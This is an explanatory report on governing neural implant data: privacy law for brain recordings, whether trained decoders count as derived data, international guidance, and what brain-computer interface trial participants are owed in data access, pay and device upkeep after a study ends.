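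*Global brain research in the era of national data sovereignty* (2026) warns that governments increasingly treat data as a national asset, and calls for an international body to align the rules for neuroscience. The problem is acute for implants because so few recordings exist. Most people with long-term implanted BCIs are in China, while most public speech recordings come from the United States. If recordings cannot leave either country, researchers will find it harder to test whether a decoder works in people with different languages and devices.

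### Models trained on restricted recordings

Restricting access to recordings achieves little if anyone can download a model trained on them and recover what they contained. At a 2026 meeting of the NIH BRAIN Initiative's neuroethics group, Josue Ortega Caro, who works on a foundation model for brain scans, warned that users can sometimes reconstruct training data from large language models. Members proposed appointing a data fiduciary, a person or body with a duty to protect the interests of the people whose data trained a model.

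NIH has already restricted the use of data from its controlled-access repositories in generative AI models, according to a summary by the University of Pittsburgh. The draft policy has no separate rule on models, but it covers research that derives data from human data, and a decoder's weights might count as derived data. In that case, a team could not freely publish a decoder like the ones released with T12's and T15's recordings. Otherwise, a team could restrict access to the recordings and still post the decoder publicly.

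In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For the model to count as anonymous, its developer has to show that the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. A model pretrained on thousands of patients might meet this standard, but a decoder trained on one named volunteer would have much more difficulty, because its weights describe how that person's brain produces speech.

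The simplest rule for archives would be to give a decoder trained on one person's recordings the same access level as the recordings themselves. If a working decoder for T15 were public, a stranger who obtained T15's home recordings would not need to train one.

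## Privacy laws for neural data

In the United States, the law that protects recordings from a brain implant depends mostly on who holds them. Different laws apply to recordings from a hospital, a university trial, a company trial and a device on the market.

| Who holds the recordings | Main protection | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital treating epilepsy or Parkinson's disease | HIPAA, the health privacy law | When the hospital de-identifies a copy, or sends one with the patient's permission to somebody HIPAA does not bind |
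| University running a trial | The consent form and the Common Rule, plus HIPAA at some universities | State privacy laws rarely reach universities or research data |
| Company running a trial | The consent form and the FDA's consent rules | HIPAA binds the hospital that does the surgery, but usually not the company |
| Company selling a device | Its own privacy policy, and in a few states a neural data law | State laws exempt data that HIPAA already covers |

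### Where HIPAA applies and where it stops

HIPAA applies to health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, most doctors and hospitals, and contractors that handle health data for any of them. When a hospital records an epilepsy patient's seizures, staff can use the recording for treatment and billing without the patient's permission. For research, they generally need the patient's signed authorisation or a waiver from an ethics committee or similar board.

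HIPAA and state medical privacy laws generally protect neural data from medical settings, according to Perseus Strategies (2024), a law firm whose managing director is also counsel to the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group. This describes clinical recordings fairly but not research. A university laboratory that does not treat patients usually falls outside HIPAA, and a university that also runs a hospital can limit HIPAA's coverage to the parts that provide care. Kristen Mathews, the privacy lawyer working with implant users on consent forms, told The Record that HIPAA does not protect the neural data from some studies.

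Two copies of one recording can have different legal protection. Suppose an epilepsy patient signs an authorisation and the hospital sends a copy of the recording to a psychology department. HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not the department's, and the authorisation form has to warn the patient that this can happen. If the hospital de-identifies the copy first, it needs no authorisation to send it, and HIPAA no longer applies to that copy.

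HIPAA protects a patient's information for 50 years after death, while the Common Rule protects only living participants. This matters to volunteers with ALS, but HIPAA covers only the copies held by a hospital or another organisation bound by HIPAA.

HIPAA also gives patients a right to copies of the records that clinicians use to make decisions about them, although a hospital can suspend that right during a trial if the participant agreed to this at enrolment. This right probably doesn't cover research recordings that play no part in a patient's care, so HIPAA would be little help to Buckwalter, who cannot get his own recordings from Caltech. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, but they can complain to the health department, which decides whether to act.

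A company that handles recordings on a clinic's behalf must follow HIPAA, but one that collects them directly from its customers, for instance through an app, usually need not. Federal oversight of the second company falls mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can pursue unfair or deceptive practices. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, points out that the FTC judges such practices case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices, which is the FDA's job. The FTC could act against a company that broke a promise about brain recordings, but no federal rule specifies what the company has to promise.

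### State laws on neural data

Colorado passed the first state law on neural data in 2024. Five states had such a law in force by December 2026, and two more laws were scheduled to take effect.

| State and law | In force from | What counts as neural data | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, HB 24-1058 | August 2024 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system that a device can process | Consent before use |
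| California, SB 1223 | January 2025 | Measurements of either system, but nothing inferred from other information | Customers can limit use to what the product or service needs |
| Montana, SB 163 | October 2025 | Measurements of either system, but not bodily effects such as breathing rate | Separate consents for different uses, including research |
| Vermont, Act 101 | May 2026 | No definition | Six rights, with no penalties |
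| Connecticut, SB 1295 | July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system only | Consent before use |
| Delaware, HB 380 | January 2027 | A type of sensitive data, and inferences from other data can also count as sensitive | Consent before use |
| Vermont, S.71 | January 2028 | A type of sensitive data | Consent, limits on purpose and risk assessments |

Connecticut's definition of neural data leaves out data from wristbands that pick up nerve signals on their way to the hand (Spivack and Victory, 2025, *Neural Data State Tracker Chart*). This does not affect implants, because an electrode inside the skull measures the central nervous system.

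The wording of Colorado's law could determine whether it covers speech decoders. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Protect Privacy of Biological Data* (2024), places neural data in a wider category called biological data, which covers only data used or intended to be used for identification. A speech decoder turns signals into words without needing to identify anyone, so its maker could argue that the law does not apply. However, the findings in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) list neural data separately and without that condition, so the state could argue that it does.

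California's law gives neural data the weakest protection by default. A company can collect the data without asking for consent, and customers must act to limit its use to what an average consumer would reasonably expect from the product or service (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024). Montana's law gives the strongest default protection. Legislators added neural data to the state's genetic privacy act, so companies need separate consents, which Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) describes. This comes closest to the tiered consent that suits shared recordings.

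The Vermont General Assembly's Act 101, *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), recognises that every individual has rights including mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought and the right to change a decision about neurotechnology. Unlike the other laws, it is not limited to consumers, so its wording would include a patient on an epilepsy ward or a volunteer in a trial. But it sets no duties or penalties. According to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have let people sue, but the legislature removed that provision. A state advisory council must recommend further protections and definitions by 15 January 2027.

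### How the exemptions leave implants out

*Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026) states that every state consumer privacy law exempts data covered by HIPAA, and that many exempt non-profit organisations and universities. The Record reported that these laws do not cover research studies or clinical trials. California's law applies only to for-profit businesses above a certain size. It also exempts data from trials that follow the Common Rule, the FDA's rules or international standards for good clinical practice, but limits the sale or sharing of those data without consent.

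California's neural data law does not protect T15's recordings, because the University of California, Davis is not a business and the recordings come from a trial. It would not protect recordings from a volunteer in a company's trial either, because the trial exemption also applies to companies.

These exemptions are harder to defend because the research rules don't give participants equivalent rights. Consumer privacy laws generally let people see, correct and delete their data. The Common Rule gives participants no right to get a copy of their recordings or have them deleted. Someone who wears a meditation headband in Colorado can therefore have more legal control over their brain recordings than a research participant with electrodes in their cortex.

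The state laws would apply most clearly to people who have bought an implant that sends their recordings straight to the manufacturer. There are now few such people in the United States. Clinics manage the stimulators now on the market, so HIPAA protects at least the clinic's copy of the data. The state laws may prove more useful when a speech implant with its own app goes on sale.

Even then, the laws would cover the recordings but possibly not the decoder. Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, told KFF Health News that the spirit of the laws in Colorado, California and Montana is to protect the data, not to regulate algorithms that use them. A company might be able to delete a customer's recordings on request but keep a model trained on them.

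### Bills in Congress and in California

The United States has no federal law on neural data. Three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025, which would have the FTC study the subject and recommend rules but would not set any. A broader bill, the proposed SECURE Data Act, could weaken the state laws. EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) warns that the bill has an extraordinarily broad preemption provision, which would stop states from passing stronger protections than the federal ones. EPIC is a privacy group that supported Delaware's law, so it is not a neutral source, but preemption is a real risk for rules that exist only in state law.

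California's 2026 session produced one law specifically on neural data, Assembly Bill 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools that infer a worker's emotions or collect neural data. According to HR Dive, it allows such tools for safety and sets a penalty for each violation. LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* reports that legislators removed neural data from a 2025 workplace bill to win enough votes, but Newsom vetoed the bill anyway.

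LAist also described a 2026 bill to ban the sale of sensitive personal information, including neural data. Newsom vetoed what appears to be the same measure, calling its "categorical ban" "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. A third bill, SB 923, became law. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), it extends the right to delete data to cover what a business got from other sources, not only from the customer. That could help someone whose recordings had passed from one company to another, unless the recordings came from a trial.

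### International texts and who must follow them

Four international bodies have recently published texts on neural data. None of the texts is legally binding, although one interprets a treaty that is.

The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. A UNESCO recommendation commits governments to report on what they have done about it, but patients cannot enforce it in court. The 2024 draft went further than most legislation. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) explains that the draft introduced the term "cognitive biometric data", which includes heart rate, eye movements and other bodily signals that can reveal a mental state. Ienca and Farahany were in the expert group that wrote the draft.

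In October 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a policy analysis of neurodata governance that draws on 16 companies in six countries. It makes five recommendations, including common standards and clearer rules on how to classify the data. In *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, LaCasse quotes Jared Genser, the Neurorights Foundation's counsel, on the paper's most telling result, that the companies reported dealing with medical device regulators but almost none had dealt with a data protection authority. This is a serious gap for implants, since the FDA's guidance on implanted BCIs has no heading on privacy.

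The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the European Commission. Its September 2026 Statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, argues that rules on personal data are not enough. The group wants governments to look at whole "neuro-AI infrastructures", meaning the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices that turn brain activity into a product. This would cover the decoder, which the US state laws largely do not. The group acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses are still unevenly developed.

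The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neurosciences* (2025) come closest to binding law. The council is a human rights body separate from the European Union, and its Convention 108 on data protection binds the countries that have ratified it. The guidelines mostly interpret a modernised version of the convention, which did not yet have enough ratifications to take effect when the draft appeared. Square brackets in the draft mark unsettled wording.

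Unlike the US state laws, the draft guidelines explicitly include implants, health care and medical research. Anyone holding neural data would have to delete the data if the use became incompatible with the original purpose. The drafters concede that it is difficult to isolate the signals relevant to one purpose from a continuous recording. The modernised convention treats further scientific research as compatible with the original purpose when suitable safeguards are in place, so the deletion rule would probably not stop another laboratory from training a decoder on shared recordings.

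Binding rules exist outside the United States. The GDPR applies across the European Union. China's 2021 personal information law treats medical and biometric information as sensitive and requires separate consent to process it. Chile added protection for brain activity to its constitution in 2021. As a result, according to Magee and colleagues, Emotiv had to delete its scalp recordings of a former Chilean senator in 2023. That case involved a consumer headset, not an implant, but it is a rare example of one person forcing a company to erase neural data.

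### Whether brain data need their own category

Neurorights are proposed human rights that protect the brain and mind. The one most relevant to recordings is mental privacy, a person's control over who learns what they think and feel. Supporters argue that neural data deserve special treatment because they come from processes that precede behaviour, and people cannot hold back this brain activity the way they can hold back a remark. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, gave KFF Health News another reason: better technology may extract more from old recordings.

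There was also a legal reason for a new category. Magee and colleagues point out that California's older definition of biometric data covered only data that could establish a person's identity. Signals a company used to infer someone's mental state might therefore have had no special protection.

Daniel Solove, a privacy law professor, agrees that protecting neural data is necessary but considers it far from sufficient. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) objects that many legal definitions are too narrow because they leave out the peripheral nervous system. His larger objection is that companies can now learn a great deal about mental activity from data that don't come from brain sensors. He concludes that lawmakers have to rethink how they regulate personal data in general. Magee and colleagues identify a similar problem but propose a smaller change, widening the protected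 category to all cognitive biometric data.

An implant's signals could lead a company to conclude that a customer is becoming depressed, and so could phone data showing slower typing, less sleep and fewer trips out of the house. In this example, the customer bought both devices, lives in a state with a neural data law and is not in any trial.

| What the company holds | From the implant | From the phone |
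|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Sensitive in most of these states, though arguable in Colorado | Mostly ordinary personal data, apart from precise location |
| Conclusion that the customer is depressed | Sensitive | Usually sensitive too, as information about health |
| Conclusion that the customer is angry with their boss | Probably sensitive, because it comes from neural data | Usually ordinary personal data |
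| A California employer uses AI to detect that anger at work | Banned, except for safety | Banned, except for safety |

The row on depression supports Solove's argument. An insurer that learns of the illness can do the same harm whichever device revealed it, and health privacy rules already treat the two conclusions much alike. The row on anger supports his argument more strongly, because the state laws protect the same fact about the same person in only one of the two cases. Farahany also told CalMatters, whose article LAist republished, that neural data currently reveal less about workers than their keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate do. A law limited to brain sensors would miss most of the companies now making such inferences.

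The row on raw data supports a separate category, at least for implants. Recordings from the speech motor cortex already reveal some imagined words, and decoders trained on such recordings keep improving, whereas typing speed will probably never reveal a sentence that someone decided not to type. People can also leave a phone at home, but T15 would have to give up his best means of speaking to stop his implant recording. These arguments are much weaker for a four-electrode headset, so they support a category for signals from inside the skull better than one for all neural data.

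One practical reply to Solove is that legislators have passed narrow laws on neural data in state after state, whereas California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a general ban on selling sensitive data. That single veto doesn't show that broad reform is impossible, especially since Newsom had vetoed a narrower workplace bill the year before. Broad categories also have drawbacks. Washington University complained that the NIH draft defined health data so widely, including height and weight, that it would put heavy controls on harmless research. A law that treated every signal from which someone could infer a mood as sensitive would likewise restrict harmless uses of step counts and typing data.

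State proposals still differ on whether neural data includes information derived from behaviour, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States*. Delaware's new law instead treats an inference as sensitive when a company uses it to reveal something in a protected category, whatever data it came from. California's workplace law goes further by restricting both the collection of neural data and the inference of emotions from any source.

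The best approach is to regulate raw implant recordings differently from conclusions about a person. Raw recordings need strict rules from the moment of collection, because nobody knows what later decoders will extract from them. The rules for conclusions should depend on how they are used, because the harm does not depend on which sensor the data came from.

For most people with implants, though, the exemptions matter more than the definitions. If the customer in the example had received the implant in a trial, state law would still protect data from the phone but not from the implant. Legislators could keep the research exemption for work that an ethics committee has approved, but end it when a company reuses the recordings to build a product. Trial participants would then have at least the same rights over those recordings as headband buyers have over theirs.

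## What participants are owed when a study ends

Stronger rights over recordings would not keep a volunteer's implant working, because a speech decoder relies on a research team, funding and a regulator's permission. Any of these can end while the electrodes still pick up a good signal. The United States has no uniform requirement that anyone provide any services after a neural implant study, according to *What happens after a neural implant study?*.

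### What stops when a trial closes

The table takes a system like T15's as its example. The last column is a reasoned guess at what its user would face.

| What the device needs | Who provides it during the trial | What follows when that stops |
|---|---|---|
| Care of the hardware | Clinicians check the skin around the connector, and engineers replace cables and computers | Nobody spots an infection early, or one broken part ends use |
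| Recalibration | The software retrains on sentences the user confirms, and engineers repair it | Errors build up as the signals drift |
| Software and licences | The university or company supplies and updates the programs | A licence expires, or a computer update breaks a program |
| Trained people | Researchers answer calls and teach care partners the daily set-up | A small fault becomes permanent |
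| Legal permission | The sponsor holds the FDA's exemption | Continued use needs a follow-up study or another permission |

A learned decoder can therefore fail while the electrodes still work. T15's software now retrains itself, but he still needs engineers. If the trial had closed the day before they fixed the major bug in his retraining code, he would have been left with the bug.

Simpler decoders, such as Luo and colleagues' decoder for six spoken commands, stay accurate longer without recalibration. A team could install a frozen decoder of this kind before its staff move on, with a call for help among the commands, though nobody has shown that such a decoder would keep working for years.

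### People who lost a device that helped them

Ian Burkhart, who has been paralysed from the chest down since a diving accident in 2010, was the first person to try a brain implant designed for hand control. He had 96 electrodes in his motor cortex for seven and a half years and took part in two trials. Surgeons removed them in 2021 after an infection developed where a cable entered his scalp, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. He lost the arm movement he had regained, because of a medical complication rather than abandonment.

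*Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review of implant removal, describes other patients who had to have their implants removed because of a trial's financial constraints. Some were willing to take out second mortgages to keep them. Experts also told GAO that some trial participants had a BCI removed because there was no money or medical support after the trial.

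*Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such losses affect people. One participant said of losing a device, "It was like taking away that part of myself that made me complete." Another, whose stimulator treats depression, said that it works "only as long as I've got a working device". Symptoms can return worse than before the trial, which doctors call a rebound effect.

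Foulkes and colleagues report that most participants end up living with a deactivated implant. The implant can make an MRI scan difficult to arrange, and a deep brain stimulator can make its owner ineligible for other trials. These accounts show that people lose working devices, but not how often.

Most of this evidence concerns stimulators. A person who loses a speech decoder would not have a rebound in symptoms, but may have no other way to communicate. The Utrecht participant had an eye-gaze device when she enrolled, but later lost her eye movements to ALS. A plan to return people with ALS to whatever they used before the trial may therefore depend on an ability they have since lost.

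Any of several parties can cause participants to lose the use of their implants. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* explains that insurers may refuse to pay for upkeep because the device is experimental, and that manufacturers may stop making compatible parts or software, or go out of business. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* adds that ethics committees may approve studies without a post-trial plan, and that research teams may be unable to negotiate continued access with the manufacturer.

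### What the Pioneers published

Participants set out their own terms in *OUR BCI* (2026), released on 10 November by the BCI Pioneers Coalition, an online forum led by people who have taken part in implanted BCI trials. Burkhart, the coalition's founder, developed the project with Amanda van Beinum, a sociologist at York University in Canada, and Jennifer Chandler, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. Galen Buckwalter, Scott Imbrie and Buz Chmielewski were the other participant leads, and a Canadian research council funded the work.

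Members talked over Zoom between October 2025 and October 2026. The researchers ran the discussions, organised what people said and helped with drafting, but the judgements and priorities are the participants' own. This approach is unusual. *Why We Need Community-Based Participatory Research (CBPR) in Neuroethics* (2026) argues that ethics researchers mostly interview or survey participants once or twice, then analyse the answers for an academic audience.

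The 13 areas roughly follow the order of a trial, starting with access to trial information and eligibility, then covering informed consent, compensation, the privacy of brain data and care after the trial. In the first area, the coalition wants candidates to get help judging a trial's financial protections, data practices and post-trial plans before they join, and to have contact details for people who have already been through a trial. It also asks health professionals not to withhold information about trials, since the choice belongs to the candidate.

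The coalition hopes for a binding code of practice that ethics committees, funders and regulators could enforce. Until then, it asks research teams to turn the relevant recommendations into written plans with named responsibilities, timelines and funding. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review noted that some recommendations are vague and reflect a small group's feedback. Chandler calls the document "version one".

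### A participant's own recordings

The coalition regards brain data as the participant's personal information. It wants participants to be able to get their data at any time and to share it with their own doctors without being restricted by an embargo or nondisclosure agreement.

If data are treated as personal information, participants can keep a right to see them or object to a use even after a team has copied them, because the data still concern the same person. Someone who sells property, by contrast, gives up control of it. Ownership of the data is also unsettled, and Mass General Brigham lists it among the gaps in protecting implant data. A university could adopt the coalition's position in its consent form without waiting for legislators.

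Current practice is far from this. Participants told The Record that consent forms typically bar them from accessing their own data, so they also can't share it with other scientists. Buckwalter says researchers "have a piece of me there".

Patients and doctors may be unable to interpret the raw recordings, but other forms of the data are easier to store or use. Storing all 3,801 hours of T15's home use as raw signals would have taken about 210 terabytes, and a family doctor could do nothing with the files. The features his decoder uses would take up about 700 gigabytes at two bytes per value, which fits on a portable drive. A one-page summary of signal strength, word errors and failed electrodes over time would be more useful to a neurologist. In the Utrecht participant, fading signals came with a shrinking brain, a change a doctor would want to know about.

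Research measurements can also mislead, because most have not been validated for diagnosis. A doctor might order tests because of a change that means nothing. This risk is a reason to share the data carefully, not to withhold it. Teams could label the summary as research data and offer a call with someone who can explain it. Some participants, including Buckwalter, want the files for their own projects, not for a diagnosis.

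An emergency doctor may need to know at once where a participant's electrodes are and whether a scan is safe. Sharing this with a doctor bound by medical confidentiality poses little risk to the interests that embargoes and nondisclosure agreements protect, which are a laboratory's first publication and a company's designs.

Participants have the strongest reason to want access to their data when the trial ends. If another laboratory or company takes over a person's care, it will need the recordings, the labelled sentences and the trained decoder to restore their speech quickly. Without them, a person who may tire easily has to start again. An exit plan should therefore include a complete copy in a documented format, for the participant to keep or entrust to someone else. Some people may prefer a trusted custodian because a copy at home is easier to steal, and T15's would include his private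 conversations.

### Pay and credit

Burkhart went to the laboratory two or three days a week for four hours at a time, which he describes as easily a part-time job. If he kept to that schedule 50 weeks a year for seven and a half years, he would have spent between 3,000 and 4,500 hours there. The coalition asks researchers to recognise and compensate such work.

Ethics committees worry that pay can induce people to take risks they would otherwise refuse. This concern is serious when a study offers a large sum for agreeing to brain surgery, but much less so when it pays an hourly rate for sessions after the surgery, when the main risk has passed. Committees also allow studies to offer people who cannot speak the chance to talk again, which is a far greater inducement than money.

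The timing and conditions of payment matter more than the amount. A bonus for finishing the study would penalise anyone who left early, so a team should pay for each session as it happens. Payment also should not depend on keeping the implant. Foulkes and colleagues note that many people in deep brain stimulation trials live only on social security and disability benefits. Earnings can reduce some benefits, so a team should work out the effect with each participant before the first payment.

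Burkhart suggests that participants might like to be co-authors of papers or to be publicly named as collaborators. Either would identify a participant otherwise protected by a code such as T16, so the choice has to be the participant's. Journals generally expect authors to approve a paper and answer for its contents, so authorship suits someone who wants to work on the manuscript. A named acknowledgement could suit someone who only wants recognition for taking part in the sessions.

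### What NIH, sponsors and courts offer

The coalition asks researchers to maintain devices for a reasonable period after a trial, give participants plenty of time to prepare for removal surgery, and set aside extra money for those who need support. NIH had reached related conclusions earlier, through a May 2022 workshop and a later paper. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Continuing trial responsibilities for implantable neural devices* describes the paper's advice to plan for participants' needs from the start of a project and to explain during consent what care and expenses may follow. The initiative's neuroethics working group reduced this to two principles, having a plan and telling participants about it.

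| Question | BCI Pioneers Coalition | NIH analysis | What funders and sponsors commit to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Written responsibilities, timelines and funding | A plan from the start | Some NIH grants require a long-term care plan |
| Telling participants | Post-trial plans, before they join | Likely care and costs, during consent | Varies by trial |
| Upkeep and removal | Support for a reasonable period, notice, and money for removal | Considers which needs somebody should cover | Company support is often temporary and limited |
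| Data, pay and credit | Access on request, compensation, recognition | Outside the two principles | Mostly whatever the consent form allows |

Planning is the easiest of these to require, and it has become more common. Foulkes and colleagues cite an international survey of investigators in which 88% had put a post-trial plan in their ethics submission, but only 77% had put one in the consent agreement. These figures may overstate how common planning is, since investigators who answer such a survey probably take the issue more seriously than those who don't. A plan may also give participants little, since many consent forms tell them to ask their insurer to pay and, if it refuses, to pay themselves.

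Ethics committees do not reliably catch gaps in plans for the end of a study. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, a study of Dutch committees, found that plans differed widely on follow-up, continued access and removal. For BCI trials, it found no mention of what should happen if a stakeholder pulled out. By contrast, the NIH BRAIN Initiative's grant guidelines require a plan for maintaining and eventually removing an invasive device. Monash Lens' *Experimental brain implants are on the rise* describes a panel of 24 Australian experts who drew up recommendations when there were no rules for suspended trials and discontinued devices. *Consent in flux* identifies a similar gap in China.

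Since 2013, the drug company Roche has had a public policy of deciding early what participants will need after a trial and choosing sites that can continue basic services, with the aim of leaving nobody worse off. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of research ethics, sponsors and researchers should also arrange continued access before a study begins. Participants cannot enforce either the policy or the declaration in a US court.

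US courts have also ruled against participants. In *Abney v. Amgen* (2006), people with Parkinson's disease asked a federal court to make Amgen continue supplying an experimental treatment after the company ended a trial. The appeals court refused because Amgen had not signed the consent agreement, was not bound by the investigators' assurances, and had no duty to put participants' interests first.

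The judges also doubted that the treatment was safe and effective. That doubt would be harder to justify for a speech implant somebody uses all day, but the reasoning about contracts would still apply. A promise to maintain the implant therefore protects participants most when whoever controls the funding signs it.

### Who pays, and for how long

An NIH summary, *Ethical Challenges of Human Research with Neural Devices*, recommends that researchers, manufacturers, funders and health care institutions share responsibility for clarifying who does what. Two-thirds of the surveyed trials divided responsibility. *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships* points out the risk that nobody carries out a shared duty. One named party should have to act first and then recover the cost from the others.

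Sponsors' main objection is that lifelong upkeep has no limit. Its expected cost does have one, however. Let *c* be the yearly cost of supporting one person, and *s* the probability that someone using the device this year will still be using it next year:

$$\text{expected cost} = c\,(1 + s + s^2 + \dots) = \frac{c}{1-s}$$

Suppose *s* is 0.7 for people with ALS, most of whom die within a few years, and 0.95 for people with spinal cord injuries. Lifelong support then costs an average of 3.3 years' upkeep for the first group and 20 for the second. A five-year limit would cut these to 2.8 and 4.5. The probabilities are invented, but the pattern should hold. Lifelong support for people with ALS would cost a sponsor only slightly more than time-limited support, while for people with spinal cord injuries it would cost far more.

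The yearly cost is the harder problem, because supporting one user takes nearly as many engineers as supporting 20. Several trials could share a maintenance team, but only if their devices and software were similar enough.

A small company that goes bankrupt cannot keep its promises to participants. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* recommends that a study begin only if it has enough money for participants either to leave and have the implant removed or to refuse removal and keep it. It also recommends securing spare parts and the knowledge needed to repair hardware and software. A company could put the money in a trust that its creditors cannot reach, and deposit its code with a third party. Publicly funded studies need a reserve too. The depression patient's remark comes from a 2025 news report about how NIH cuts affected people with experimental implants.

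Saver and Saver (2026) accept that abandonment is a hazard but warn that special rules for neural implants could deter research. That would hurt the people the rules are meant to help, and some volunteers would rather join a trial with no upkeep than have no trial. This is a strong objection to a duty of lifelong support, which could stop a university from running a first study in three people. It is a much weaker objection to requiring a reserve to pay for removal, because a person who cannot afford to have an implant taken out is not fully free to withdraw. Approval should therefore depend on the sponsor having money for removal. A sponsor could offer upkeep for a fixed period, provided that it states the length before surgery and signs the promise itself.
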